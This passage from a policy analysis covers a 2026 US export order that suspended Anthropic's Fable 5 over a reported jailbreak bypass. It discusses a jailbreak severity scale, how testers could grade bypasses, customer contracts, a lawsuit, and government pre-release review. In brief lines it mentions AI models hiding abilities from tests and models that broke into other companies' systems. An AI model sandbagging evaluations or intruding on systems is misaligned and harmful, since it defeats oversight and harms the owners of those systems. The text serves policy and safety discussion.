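On this scale, a modest disagreement about the first criterion, capability gain, could move Amazon's bypass from the bottom to well above it. If Anthropic's comparison is conclusive, the bypass is CJS-0 and the other scores are irrelevant. But if the technique could also have found flaws that other models miss, the other criteria count, and the bypass rates as more serious on some of them. It worked on more than one flaw, it was simple, and the press had described it publicly within days of the order. The manual steps that Moussouris mentions would lower the score for ease only somewhat.

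The scale has other weaknesses. A jailbreak that adds very little can still score points on three criteria if it is public and easy to use, and reviewers may not lower the result. Companies also grade jailbreaks themselves, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work on AI safety research and testing, warn that developers have an incentive to understate severity because a successful jailbreak hurts their reputation. They want independent experts to hear appeals, and developers to publish how often they overrule those experts.

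In August the two supported the CJS scale and called on other developers to join the work. No other company appears to have publicly adopted it since. Anthropic seems to use it, since it reported in September finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether it had found less severe ones. Google helped with the draft, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right way to handle jailbreaks.

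The scale grades findings but doesn't set a level at which a government should act or commit Anthropic to a withdrawal. The company promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity of the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. CNAS is slightly more explicit about the possible responses, which range from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access. It says that higher risk warrants a stronger and faster response, but it doesn't set the thresholds.

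### Tests that could settle a dispute within days

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for new jailbreaks. They would reproduce each attack and its variants, try them on models from across the industry, and grade the results. In June, this could have started on the Friday afternoon if Amazon, the government and Anthropic had all shared the prompts and outputs. AISI's work on Fable 5 suggests that skilled testers need only hours or days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent clearinghouse. That would prevent the department issuing an order from also grading the evidence for it.

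The testers would need better access than ordinary customers have. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 before the suspension because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. To compare Fable 5 with weaker models, testers have to know which model answered.

They would also need harder material than Amazon used. Suppose they collect 50 recently discovered, unpublished flaws, of which Mythos 5 finds 30 and GPT-5.5 finds 5. They then run Fable 5 with the bypass. If it finds 6, the bypass adds almost nothing to what GPT-5.5 can do, and Anthropic can fix the weakness while the model stays on sale. If it finds 28, the bypass has given the public most of the capability Anthropic reserved for its partners, and the case is strong for suspending access until a fix holds up against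 variants of the attack.

Anthropic's records could have helped investigators check the suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. The company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, and the model had been on sale for only three days, so nearly every request should still have been on file. Investigators could have searched for the technique and checked whether anyone who used it had obtained a dangerous answer, though they might not have learned who was behind an account, particularly one at a reseller.

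Some results would still not settle whether to withdraw the model. If Fable 5 with the bypass found 15 of the 50 flaws, it would have found three times as many as GPT-5.5 and half as many as Mythos 5. Officials would then have to decide whether that made it too dangerous, and the company could predict their decision only if officials had published a threshold before the test.

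## What customers lose and what they are owed

While officials and Anthropic argued over how dangerous Fable 5 was, the companies using it had to find a replacement. Their contracts entitled them to very little compensation. Anthropic's terms allowed it to suspend its services to comply with the law without paying for any losses, and its competitors and resellers have similar terms.

### How a withdrawal reaches a business

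When a model is withdrawn, people using the provider's own app can pick another, but a business can lose the model in several places at once, including some it has forgotten about. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 disappeared at the same time from Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Running sessions began to fail, while new requests went to another model without notice.

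Having a second source for the same model did not help customers. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, had offered Fable 5 through both its Bedrock service and a separate Claude Platform on AWS. On 12 June it told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). IsDown, which tracks cloud outages, listed the incident as minor, which was accurate for Bedrock as a whole because every other model kept working.

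AWS had advertised Fable 5 as able to work on complex tasks for long periods without intervention, and a sudden cut-off does more damage during such a task than during a chat. A chatbot user loses one answer, but an agent that has spent three hours rewriting a payment system may leave it half rewritten, and a weaker model may not be able to finish the job.

Software that can switch models avoids most of the downtime. The day after the order, the trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) noted that teams whose software was not tied to one model could move to Opus 4.8. But if the switch happens automatically, a company may not notice that its product now behaves differently from the version it tested.

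### Why a substitute needs testing, and sometimes consent

Even two models from the same company can answer the same request differently. A developer may spend weeks adjusting instructions until one model reliably summarises contracts in the right format and flags the right clauses. Another model may miss a clause, or add a paragraph that the next program can't read. The developer has to run the tests again, and the worst failures look like normal answers.

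Some customers also fine-tune a model, training it further on their own examples. Those examples remain the customer's content under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, but the customer would have to repeat the training on the substitute model, if that model allows fine-tuning.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their internal policies, promises to customers, limits on data handling, validation procedures and industry rules before sending work to another model. A bank may have to validate a new model before using it in lending decisions. A law firm's client may have approved only one specific AI tool. If the substitute comes from a different company, confidential documents will go to a new recipient, which the client may have to approve first.

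Moving from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 avoided the last problem, because the customer stayed with Anthropic. A small firm without regulated customers might have switched in an afternoon, but a hospital could easily have needed longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

### What the contracts promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover business customers. OpenAI has a similar services agreement, whose current version dates from January 2026. *OpenAI Business Terms*, from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, indicates that this version kept the main rules on suspension, refunds and liability from the May 2025 text. AWS (2026) promises longer notice in its customer agreement and covers Bedrock's uptime in a separate document.

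| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension to comply with law | Yes, with reasonable efforts to give written notice | Yes, with reasonable efforts to give notice first | Can suspend use that exposes it to liability, or end the agreement to comply with a law or government request |
| Notice before removing a product | No set period for a single model; 30 days to end the whole contract | An email if an update materially reduces the service; no set period beforehand | 12 months for material functions, with exceptions for emergencies and legal compliance |
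| Uptime | No promise | No percentage in the main agreement | 99.9% a month for Bedrock |
| Refunds | No general right in the main terms | Non-refundable fees, with limited exceptions | Credits against future Bedrock bills |
| Events beyond its control | No liability | No liability, but payment duties continue | No uptime credits |
| Limit on liability | 12 months' fees; no lost profits or cost of substitutes | 12 months' payments; no lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence | 12 months' payments for the service concerned; no lost profits |

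Anthropic's suspension clause fits the June shutdown well. The company may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes the law forbids it to serve that customer. It must make reasonable efforts to restore access once the cause is gone, but it is not liable for the consequences of the suspension.

A firm in Ohio that employed only US citizens could object that the export order did not forbid Anthropic to serve it. Anthropic could reply that it had no way to identify such firms that evening, and that the clause requires only a reasonable belief. The clause also lets Anthropic suspend a service that would become materially more expensive to provide, as Fable 5 would have if Anthropic had needed to check every user's nationality. Even if a court later ruled the order unlawful, Anthropic's belief that evening could still have been reasonable. A customer who won despite these defenses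 could not recover lost profits or the cost of a substitute.

Anthropic's business customers can end their contract at any time by giving notice. OpenAI's have a narrower right to leave. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' notice. But a customer who has promised to spend a minimum amount generally owes the rest as soon as the contract ends, unless the customer ended it for cause. It is unclear whether leaving after a downgrade counts as ending it for cause.

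The May 2025 text lists "governmental action" among the events that excuse OpenAI from providing its services. The clause does not excuse payment duties, and ConductAtlas' *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026) shows that the January version kept this exception. A customer could therefore still owe its minimum payment when a government order excuses OpenAI from supplying a model.

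Individual subscribers have separate terms and sometimes stronger rights. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital services, for example, consumers can generally cancel a contract free of charge if the provider makes the service more than slightly worse for them.

### Buying the model through a cloud company

Customers who get a model through a large cloud company instead of an AI developer can still lose it at short notice. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a "material functionality", but it does not owe that notice if it has to comply with the law. Losing one of Bedrock's many models might not count as losing a material functionality. AWS can also end an agreement to satisfy a government request, even without a legal order.

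AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic, not AWS, as the seller of Claude models. The customer accepts a version of Anthropic's own terms, dated August 2025, with the same clauses on suspension and liability. A company that bought Fable 5 through Bedrock therefore got a second contract but little extra protection against the order.

### Planned retirements and the return of GPT-4o

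Providers regularly retire old models, usually to free computing power for newer ones. They announce a date, and until then customers can run the old model and its successor side by side. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Schematical's *Beware of AWS Bedrock's Legacy and End-Of-Life Models* quotes AWS's warning that requests to a retired model will fail, so the technical result is much the same as in June. But a careful customer has weeks to test a replacement before a scheduled retirement, while Fable 5's customers had a few hours at most.

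A company can also remove a model overnight without any legal order. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o, until then the default model, out of ChatGPT the same day. Many subscribers protested. Some preferred GPT-4o's warmer style, and others had built their working routines around it. Within about a day Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within the week. Developers who used GPT-4o through the API kept their access throughout.

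Altman also promised plenty of notice before any later removal. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day.

The protest worked because OpenAI could easily reverse its own decision. Complaining to Anthropic in June 2026 would not have gotten Fable 5 back for its customers, because Anthropic was not free to restore it. They needed the Commerce Department to change its decision, and one customer went to court to force it to.

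### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that drafts pleadings and motions for lawyers. It sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Some of its developers are Canadian nationals working from Canada, whom the order barred from Fable 5 in any case.

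In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. That right was probably weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic's standard terms make a customer's permission to use the services subject to the suspension clause, so a legal order can interrupt it at any time. Legion may have negotiated better terms. In a case against the government, the contract also served to show that the order had deprived Legion of something it was paying for.

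Legion said it had not sued its supplier, Anthropic, because the company had acted under threat of penalties and "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access", according to the passage quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic's standard terms also give customers practical reasons not to sue. A customer must try to settle a complaint for 45 days and then take it to arbitration, where the customer cannot recover lost profits. The terms allow a customer to ask a court for an injunction, but a judge would have been very unlikely to order Anthropic to defy the Commerce Department.

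Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. Winning would have brought the model back but probably would not have compensated Legion for the time without it. The Administrative Procedure Act, one of the laws Legion relied on, lets people challenge an agency's decision but not claim damages for it.

Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and, according to Gizmodo, described suddenly losing the latest tool at the centre of its development. Some of this is hard to accept at face value. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, Legion was still integrating it, and Opus 4.8 remained available. Legion argued that it could never regain competitive ground lost during a suspension, but every rival that used Fable 5 had lost it too. Legion would have lost ground to rivals using other companies' models, along with the time its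 engineers had taken from other work to build on Fable 5. A court might have found this harm serious but not existential.

No court ruled on Legion's case. On 31 July, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented Legion, confirmed that the case had ended after users regained access. Once the controls were lifted, Legion no longer had an order to overturn or access to regain. US courts sometimes rule on a short-lived dispute after it has ended if it is likely to affect the same party again, but Legion did not pursue the case that far.

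Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question remains open, and the next customer will have to bring a new case. The government can also prevent a ruling, intentionally or not, by withdrawing an order before a judge decides the case.

### A hypothetical 18 days without the model

A standard remedy for downtime would cover little of what a customer loses, even if a legal order did not cancel the remedy. For example, under the *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), AWS credits customers 10% of their monthly charges if uptime falls below 99.9%, 25% if it falls below 99%, and 100% if it falls below 95%.

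Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm normally pays $10,000 a month for one model on Bedrock and earns $5,000 a day from a product built on it. The model is unavailable for 18 days of a 30-day month, which also takes down the product. A 99.9% uptime promise allows about 43 minutes of downtime that month, and the outage lasts 600 times that long. Uptime is 12/30, or 40%, so the firm is owed the full credit.

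Because the firm pays by use, it has run up only 12 days of charges, or $4,000, and that is the most it can recover. It loses $90,000 in revenue (18 days at $5,000 a day) and spends $16,000 on engineers to look for a replacement, but saves $6,000 in model fees, so its total loss is $100,000.

| Situation | Uptime that counts | Credit | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal orders count as downtime, and the firm keeps sending requests that fail | 40% | $4,000 | 4% |
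| Legal orders count, but the firm stops sending requests at once | 100% | $0 | 0% |
| An exclusion covers legal orders | 100% | $0 | 0% |

The second row follows from how AWS measures uptime. AWS counts the service as fully available during any five-minute period in which a customer sends no requests. To get the full credit, the firm would have to keep sending requests to the unavailable model for just over a day and a half, which is 5% of the month, and save the error logs. If it moved its work to another model on Bedrock straight away, the successful requests would count towards AWS's uptime.

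The third row is the most realistic. AWS excludes downtime "caused by factors outside of our reasonable control". The June order was the government's decision, although a customer might argue that Amazon helped cause it, because its chief executive had raised the bypass with officials. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* mentions critics who said he had effectively triggered the ban. AWS also counts only requests for models that are "available on Amazon Bedrock", which arguably excludes a model it has revoked.

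The credit also shrinks as a long outage goes on. If no exclusion applied, the same firm would receive $9,333 for a two-day outage, more than twice the credit for an 18-day one, because it would have paid for 28 days of use. AWS evidently designed the scheme for technical faults that last minutes or hours, so it is poor insurance against losing a model.

### Customers abroad

The order was aimed at foreign users, so customers abroad had more reason than Americans to fear a repeat. The Next Web reports that the order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while the institute was testing the models. If a close ally's government could lose access without warning, a foreign bank or ministry could too.

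Anthropic switched Fable 5 off everywhere, so European customers lost access even if they had contracted and stored their data in Europe. Businesses in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK sign with Anthropic's Irish company under Irish law, and AWS lets customers choose where to store their data, which helps them meet European privacy rules.

Europeans were calling for less dependence on US technology before the Fable 5 order. In spring 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The European Parliament passed a resolution on technological sovereignty that July, and later in the year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. So fear of a US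 cut-off can make an organisation switch, although the court had been a direct target of US sanctions and office software is easier to replace than a frontier model.

There is much less evidence that anyone switched AI provider because of the June order. Nobody appears to have published figures on customers who left, and Fable 5 was back in under three weeks. Anthropic warned investors that government actions like this could harm its customer relationships, but that isn't evidence that any customers left. A European firm that made the easiest switch during the shutdown, to Opus 4.8, still depended on Anthropic just as much.

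A firm that wants independence from US orders can download a model's weights and run it on its own machines. It then has to pay for the hardware, handle the security and possibly accept a less capable model. For most firms, keeping such a model as a backup looks more practical than giving up American models.

### What customers can do in advance

Greenberg Traurig advises starting with a list of every tool that can call a frontier model, directly or through another company's software. The list should include aliases (alternative names for a model) and fallback rules. The firm also suggests checking which foreign employees and contractors can reach the model, and recording when access stopped and what replaced the model. That record could help answer an export inquiry or a client who asks months later which model drafted a document.

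Most of the delay in switching comes from testing the new model and getting customers' consent, and a company can do both in advance. It can run its usual tests on a second provider's model every few months, and get customers to approve a named substitute when they sign. In the hypothetical above, suppose a tested fallback would save 80% of the $100,000 loss and the chance of such a shutdown is 10% a year. Keeping the fallback ready is then worth up to $8,000 a year.

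A company should also compare its own promises with its model provider's. If it guarantees its customers 99.9% uptime and the provider guarantees nothing, it has to cover losses from the provider's outages itself. The simplest fix is to exclude outages caused by government orders from the guarantee, but this passes the loss on to its customers, who can do even less about it.

### What a provider could promise

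Requiring providers to compensate customers in full would be a mistake. If Anthropic had owed customers their lost profits, it would have had a strong financial reason to keep Fable 5 running on 12 June, even if the model was dangerous. It would also have had to charge customers for what amounted to insurance against government decisions. But a provider that owes nothing has less reason to look for a narrow restriction when a complete shutdown is easier. Some less expensive duties would encourage it to look for one without making a justified withdrawal ruinous.

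The right amount of notice depends on why the provider is withdrawing the model. A provider that retires a model to save money can give several months' notice. A provider under a legal order can't, and if the model is dangerous, advance notice encourages attackers to use it before the cut-off. The provider could still promise to inform customers within an hour of the cut-off and to tell them what it knows about the cause and how long the outage is likely to last. That would be a firmer commitment than Anthropic's current promise of "reasonable efforts".

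A provider could also commit to keeping an older model available for a fixed period, and let each customer choose between switching to it automatically and getting an error message, which a hospital might prefer. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, but its standard terms do not guarantee this. Such a commitment would not help if an order covered all of a company's models, so customers who fear that still need a second provider.

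Refunds would cost providers little when customers pay by use, because those customers stop paying once the model is off. Refunds matter more to customers who have prepaid or committed to a minimum spend. A provider could reduce the commitment for each day the model is unavailable and let the customer leave without penalty after, say, two weeks. The provider would then bear a modest part of the loss, in proportion to what it had charged.

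A duty to disclose government requests would be the easiest missing duty to write, because all three companies already accept one for customers' data. If a government demands a customer's content, AWS and Anthropic promise to tell the customer unless the law forbids it, and OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to do so. None of them promises to disclose a government request to restrict or withdraw a model. Such a promise would matter most for informal requests, since a company that withdraws a model after an official's phone call can present the withdrawal as its own choice. Officials could fairly object to an immediate announcement while a security flaw is still unfixed, so a contract could give the provider 72 hours to disclose the request. Customers would then learn why they lost the model without attackers getting a warning.

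## Whether accepting voluntary review protects a release

Accepting voluntary review gives a company no legal protection, and the government can still order it to withdraw a model that officials have already tested. The practical argument for review is that it makes an export order less likely, because officials test the model before release and the company fixes the problems they find. Even if review delays the release, customers lose much less when a new model arrives late than when it is withdrawn after they have built on it.

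### What the order of 2 June provides

Government testing began before the executive order. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years by June, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In his order, President Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a regular process.

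The text in the Federal Register requires the agencies to build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's hacking ability, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its next model is to the threshold. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons would apparently not be covered.

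A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, and the two sides can then choose trusted partners who get the model early. The 30 days come before those partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they have it before everyone else does, so the public could wait much longer than a month. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, notes that a rejected draft from May allowed 90 days of government access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

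Under another clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing a model. Officials therefore can't cite that section to require a licence, but the clause does not stop them from using another law. The order leaves departments' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later Lutnick used his powers over exports. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that gave officials the full 30 days could not rely on it to challenge a later withdrawal.

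A company can decline voluntary review without a penalty. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that declining may make it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), asked whether officials might use early access to models to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. OpenAI's next release came less than a month later.

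### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. Altman discussed it at the White House in early June, before the order against Anthropic. The company knew it might have to release the model in stages, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, it didn't expect to need government approval for each customer.

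Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June, Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

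Altman told his staff about the limited release the same day, Thursday, in a memo quoted by The Information. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

About 20 companies got the model on Friday 26 June. OpenAI's public wording was milder than Altman's memo. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI told the government as a courtesy. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. Together with the memo, this suggests that officials could turn a customer down.

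OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the limits for the time being as the "strongest path to broader availability". The model was below the highest danger level under OpenAI's own standards. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The government was evidently applying a different standard, which it had not published.

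CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then did more testing while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the company could go ahead with the release (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI announced the launch date that night and made the model generally available on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

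Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he didn't describe any of them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected it to go more smoothly for the next model. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that he also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

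### "No such permission is required or granted"

A White House official denied that the government approves releases. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the June order's licensing clause.

This was correct as a statement about the executive order, under which OpenAI did not need permission to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But Altman had told his staff that the government was approving customers one at a time, and OpenAI said it had received a green light before the general release. Lutnick had used similar language about Anthropic a week earlier, writing that officials had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" was more accurate in that case,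 because Fable 5 was under a formal licence requirement.

The White House's position also makes the process harder to challenge. If officials never grant permission, they also never formally refuse it, so a company waiting for approval has no decision to challenge in court. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 but wasn't among the first 20 was in an even weaker position, since it might not have known whether OpenAI or the government had excluded it.

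### What Anthropic promised on 30 June

Anthropic published four commitments on the day the export controls ended. It described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

| Promise | What Anthropic undertook to do | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Let government partners test new models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff | Which models "materially advance" the frontier enough to qualify, and how early officials get them |
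| Information about safeguards | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse, share repairs for testing, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse planned in Trump's order | Which jailbreaks are significant, and how many hours or days "quickly" means |
| Joint research | Set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for government testing | How many people and how much computing power |
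| A common standard | Work with officials and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing | The content of the standard, which depends on rivals agreeing |

Officials can easily check a few of these commitments, such as whether Anthropic joined the clearinghouse and whether it gave them a model before launch. But a post on a company's website is not a contract with the government, so no court could make Anthropic hand over a model unless the two sides also signed an unpublished agreement. Regulators or investors could in principle take action over a misleading public statement, but they would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken a promise of "significant" computing power.

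As a more direct remedy, the Commerce Department could send another export letter. It could do so even if Anthropic had kept its word, so the threat gives the company a strong reason to cooperate, but cooperating may not prevent another letter. Anthropic's post mentions no government promise in return, such as a minimum notice period before a new order. The company asked instead for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

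### Whether review has prevented orders

OpenAI's experience is the best evidence that accepting voluntary review protects a release. The company accepted a 13-day delay, no customer lost a model they were already using, and no export order followed. The government is not known to have issued one even after someone found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, or after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

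Officials may have shown this restraint because OpenAI's cooperation earned goodwill, or because the order against Anthropic had led to weeks of criticism and a lawsuit. Those gave them reasons to avoid another order whatever OpenAI did.

Fable 5 is the best evidence that accepting voluntary review does not protect a release. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company and the government had worked on testing the model before its release, and that Anthropic had "received explicit approval to deploy". This is a stronger claim than the account in which officials merely raised no objection, and it comes from one side of the dispute. If it is accurate, Anthropic had done much of what voluntary review requires and still lost the model three days after launch.

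A review can prevent an order over problems that officials find in time, but a new discovery, like Amazon's, can make them reconsider at any moment. Anthropic's refusal to pause Fable 5 on the afternoon of 12 June probably mattered more than anything it had done before the release. A company that wants to avoid an order may therefore need to agree in advance on what it will do when someone reports a bypass. Neither the executive order nor Anthropic's promises cover this in any detail.

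Review also left OpenAI's customers uncertain about timing. On 26 June they knew only that general release would come in the "coming weeks", and they learned the date two days beforehand. Still, they could keep using the old model while they waited.

Others argue that the request to OpenAI amounted to a licensing requirement. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, wrote that the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan report that critics worry officials could use such a system to favour some companies, leaving the others with no legal recourse.

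OpenAI's case supports much of this description. The company had to wait for officials, did not know their standard, and had just seen what happened to a rival that refused. The main difference from a real licence is that OpenAI could legally have gone ahead. That freedom mattered less the more likely the government was to respond with an export letter, and nobody outside the government knew how likely that was.

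### When a company gains by waiting

A simple model shows why a company might accept a delay it dislikes. Let *d* be the company's loss from the delay, *w* its loss from a forced withdrawal, and *p* the amount by which review lowers the chance of a withdrawal. The company gains by accepting review if *d* is less than *p* × *w*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day of delay costs a company $2 million and that a forced withdrawal would cost it $150 million in lost sales, lost customers and repairs. Without review, the chance of a forced withdrawal is 30%.

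| Hypothetical review | Cost of delay (*d*) | Chance of withdrawal after review | Fall in that chance (*p*) | Expected saving (*p* × *w*) | Result of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days, strong protection | $26 million | 10% | 20 points | $30 million | Gains $4 million |
| 13 days, weak protection | $26 million | 20% | 10 points | $15 million | Loses $11 million |
| 3 days, weak protection | $6 million | 20% | 10 points | $15 million | Gains $9 million |
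| 30 days, complete protection | $60 million | 0% | 30 points | $45 million | Loses $15 million |

A quick review that gives a release a little protection can be better for the company than a slow one that protects it completely. Even complete protection saves only $45 million here, so the company should not accept a delay of more than 22 days to get it. On these numbers, Altman's condition that the process be quick matters a great deal.

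Nobody has a good estimate of *p*, and two releases in one month, under a process officials were still inventing, are far too few to provide one. The government can also change *p* by making threats. If officials raise the chance of withdrawal without review from 30% to 60%, and review still lowers it to 10%, the expected saving rises from $30 million to $75 million. The company would then accept a delay of up to 37 days, even though neither the testing nor the model's safety had improved. OpenAI's acceptance is therefore poor evidence that it found the review itself worthwhile.

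The model leaves out precedent. A company that accepts one request will find the next harder to refuse, including requests to delay AI models that officials would never have withdrawn. If accepting the first 13-day delay leads to the same delay for two such models, the total cost is $78 million, compared with a saving of $30 million.

It also treats the cost of delay as fixed, but much of that cost depends on rivals. If a competitor launches a similar model during those 13 days, some customers may sign with the competitor and not come back. The delay costs much less if the competitor has to wait too. Each company therefore has a reason to want the same review for everyone, which helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a regular process while complaining about the existing one.

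The formula also covers only the company's finances. A review that finds a serious flaw may prevent an attack on other people, and a delay may leave defenders without a tool they need. Either effect could easily be larger than the company's gain or loss.

### The framework that the White House did not publish

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August, a White House official said it had been ready on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the contents, saying that although the framework was unclassified, that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

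On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies in Washington. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among the attendees. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google and reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. The White House did not publish a list of members, so it is unclear whether the companies committed that day to submitting every covered model. Google had already given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July.

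Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks" but doesn't clearly define either term. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review. The officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

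During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, review would delay the launch and also prevent the company's engineers from using their best model for up to a month. It would also reduce the risk from models that companies use internally before anyone else has tested them.

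The framework leaves out open models (those with downloadable weights) and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. The exclusion is hard to justify by danger alone, since testing before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. The US government's difficulty in making Chinese developers submit their models also doesn't explain why an American developer of an open model should have no clear way to volunteer. Nolan found that some companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others in the industry thought the exclusion would help them catch up by sparing them the delay.

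Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to hide its abilities, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worried American officials most. There is much less reason to keep the rules on deadlines, confidentiality and the choice of partners secret. Semafor pointed out before the meeting that companies without an invitation had to decide whether to take part in a process they had not seen. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the reasoning behind any result.

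In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not published it on 10 September. Officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

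### GPT-6 and the models that followed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month after the meeting in Washington. It went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, and the company promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities.

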